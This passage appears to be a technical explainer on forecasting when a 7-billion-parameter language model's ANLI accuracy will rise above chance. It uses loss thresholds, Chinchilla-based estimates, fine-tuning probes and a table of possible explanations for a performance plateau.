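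Finding the loss threshold is a separate problem. Du and colleagues identified the threshold for MMLU only after their models had crossed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the same blog post on OpenAI's record, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### A worked forecast for a model at chance

A base model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, might score 33% on round 3 of ANLI. If its developers plan to continue training to 4 trillion tokens and want to predict when its score will rise above chance, they should first define that event. For example, they could require a score above 37.4% on the test set, which is three standard errors above chance, at two consecutive checkpoints. They should also use the same prompt at every checkpoint.

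Published results give a starting estimate. The Chinchilla law gives a rough value for each model's reducible loss.

| Model | Estimated reducible loss | ANLI result |
|---|---|---|
| The example model, after 500 billion tokens | 0.40 | At chance |
| GPT-3 13B, finished | 0.40 | At chance |
| 70-billion-parameter run, after 250 billion tokens | 0.35 | Starts to improve |
| GPT-3 175B, finished | 0.31 | 40.2% on round 3 with 50 examples |

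The example model should start to improve at about 1.3 trillion tokens if the threshold is 0.35, at 3.4 trillion if it is 0.31, and almost immediately if it is 0.40. The rough threshold of 10²³ operations gives about 2.4 trillion tokens. These models trained on different text, and the law describes finished models better than checkpoints, so these estimates give the developers only a wide range to narrow down.

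Researchers can narrow their estimate of when a model will reach a given ANLI score by taking measurements on the model itself. At each checkpoint, they can record its loss on a fixed set of unseen text and the log-probabilities of all three labels for every development item, with the labels written both as letters and as plain words. They can also fine-tune several checkpoints on random sets of ANLI training items, such as 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and train a second version of each on the hypotheses alone. They can plot separate scores for the linguist's item types, and for the items that a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI gets right and wrong. Because models tend to learn tasks in a similar order, scores on easier inference tests such as SNLI could also be an early sign of progress on ANLI.

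Suppose the fine-tuning results point to a threshold of 0.34, with a 90% range of 0.31 to 0.37. The developers could then state the forecast like this:

- a 5% chance of leaving chance by 0.85 trillion tokens
- a 50% chance by 1.6 trillion
- a 95% chance by 3.4 trillion

This range covers only the uncertainty in the fit, and the method might also fail on ANLI. It succeeded on all four benchmarks in the original study, but a method that fails half the time would still succeed on four out of four about once in 16 tries. The median forecast is also for a point at 3.2 times the compute used so far, which is further ahead than the method successfully predicted on two of the four benchmarks. If the developers allow for a 25% chance that the method fails, their 90% range becomes roughly a 70% range.

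Forecasters could test the whole procedure on OLMo 3 7B, which finished well above chance and has public checkpoints. They would make a forecast using only the checkpoints that scored at chance, then check when accuracy began to rise. One success would be weak evidence that the procedure works, but a large miss would be a good reason to widen the forecast range.

The right forecast also depends on what is causing the plateau.

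| Explanation | Sign while accuracy is flat | Forecast for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning | Corrected margins are flat too | 0.85–3.4 trillion tokens, with little idea of the score afterwards |
| Effect of the score | Corrected margins rise steadily | Extend the trend in the margins, which may give a much narrower range |
| Chance | Onset after fine-tuning varies between copies trained with different seeds | Same midpoint, with a wider range |
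| Many skills | Some item types are already above chance | A separate date for each score |
| Answer format | Plain words score above chance and letters don't | Already above chance with plain words |

If the plateau is an effect of the score, forecasts could use the margins instead of the loss threshold. Suppose the model has a bias of 0.4 in log-probability towards "neither", and its evidence for the correct answer has grown by 0.1 with each doubling of training text, to 0.3. One more doubling, to around 1 trillion tokens, would bring the evidence level with the bias, and accuracy should then start to rise.

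A promising development score could be due to chance, so the developers should confirm it on the test set. They should also widen the forecast range if the onset depends on the seed, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest it might. The fine-tuning forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 2 in either direction. If seeds shifted the onset by up to a further factor of 1.6, independently of the first error, the combined factor would be about 2.3, and the range would become 0.7 to 3.7 trillion tokens.

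If the benchmark tests many skills, the date depends on the target score. If the model gets 90% of the items right for each skill it has learned and guesses on the rest, it needs to have learned the skills for about 12% of the items to score 40%, and for 47% to score 60%. It could learn the first skill soon and the others much later, so early improvement would be weak evidence that it was close to 60%.

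The answer format would change the forecast most. If the model already scores 42% when it answers in words instead of letters, and a hypothesis-only test shows that it is using the premises, it doesn't need more pretraining to score above chance. The developers could change the prompt or briefly train the model to follow instructions. They would need a forecast only for the version with lettered answers, and could base it on when the model learns to answer easier tests with letters.
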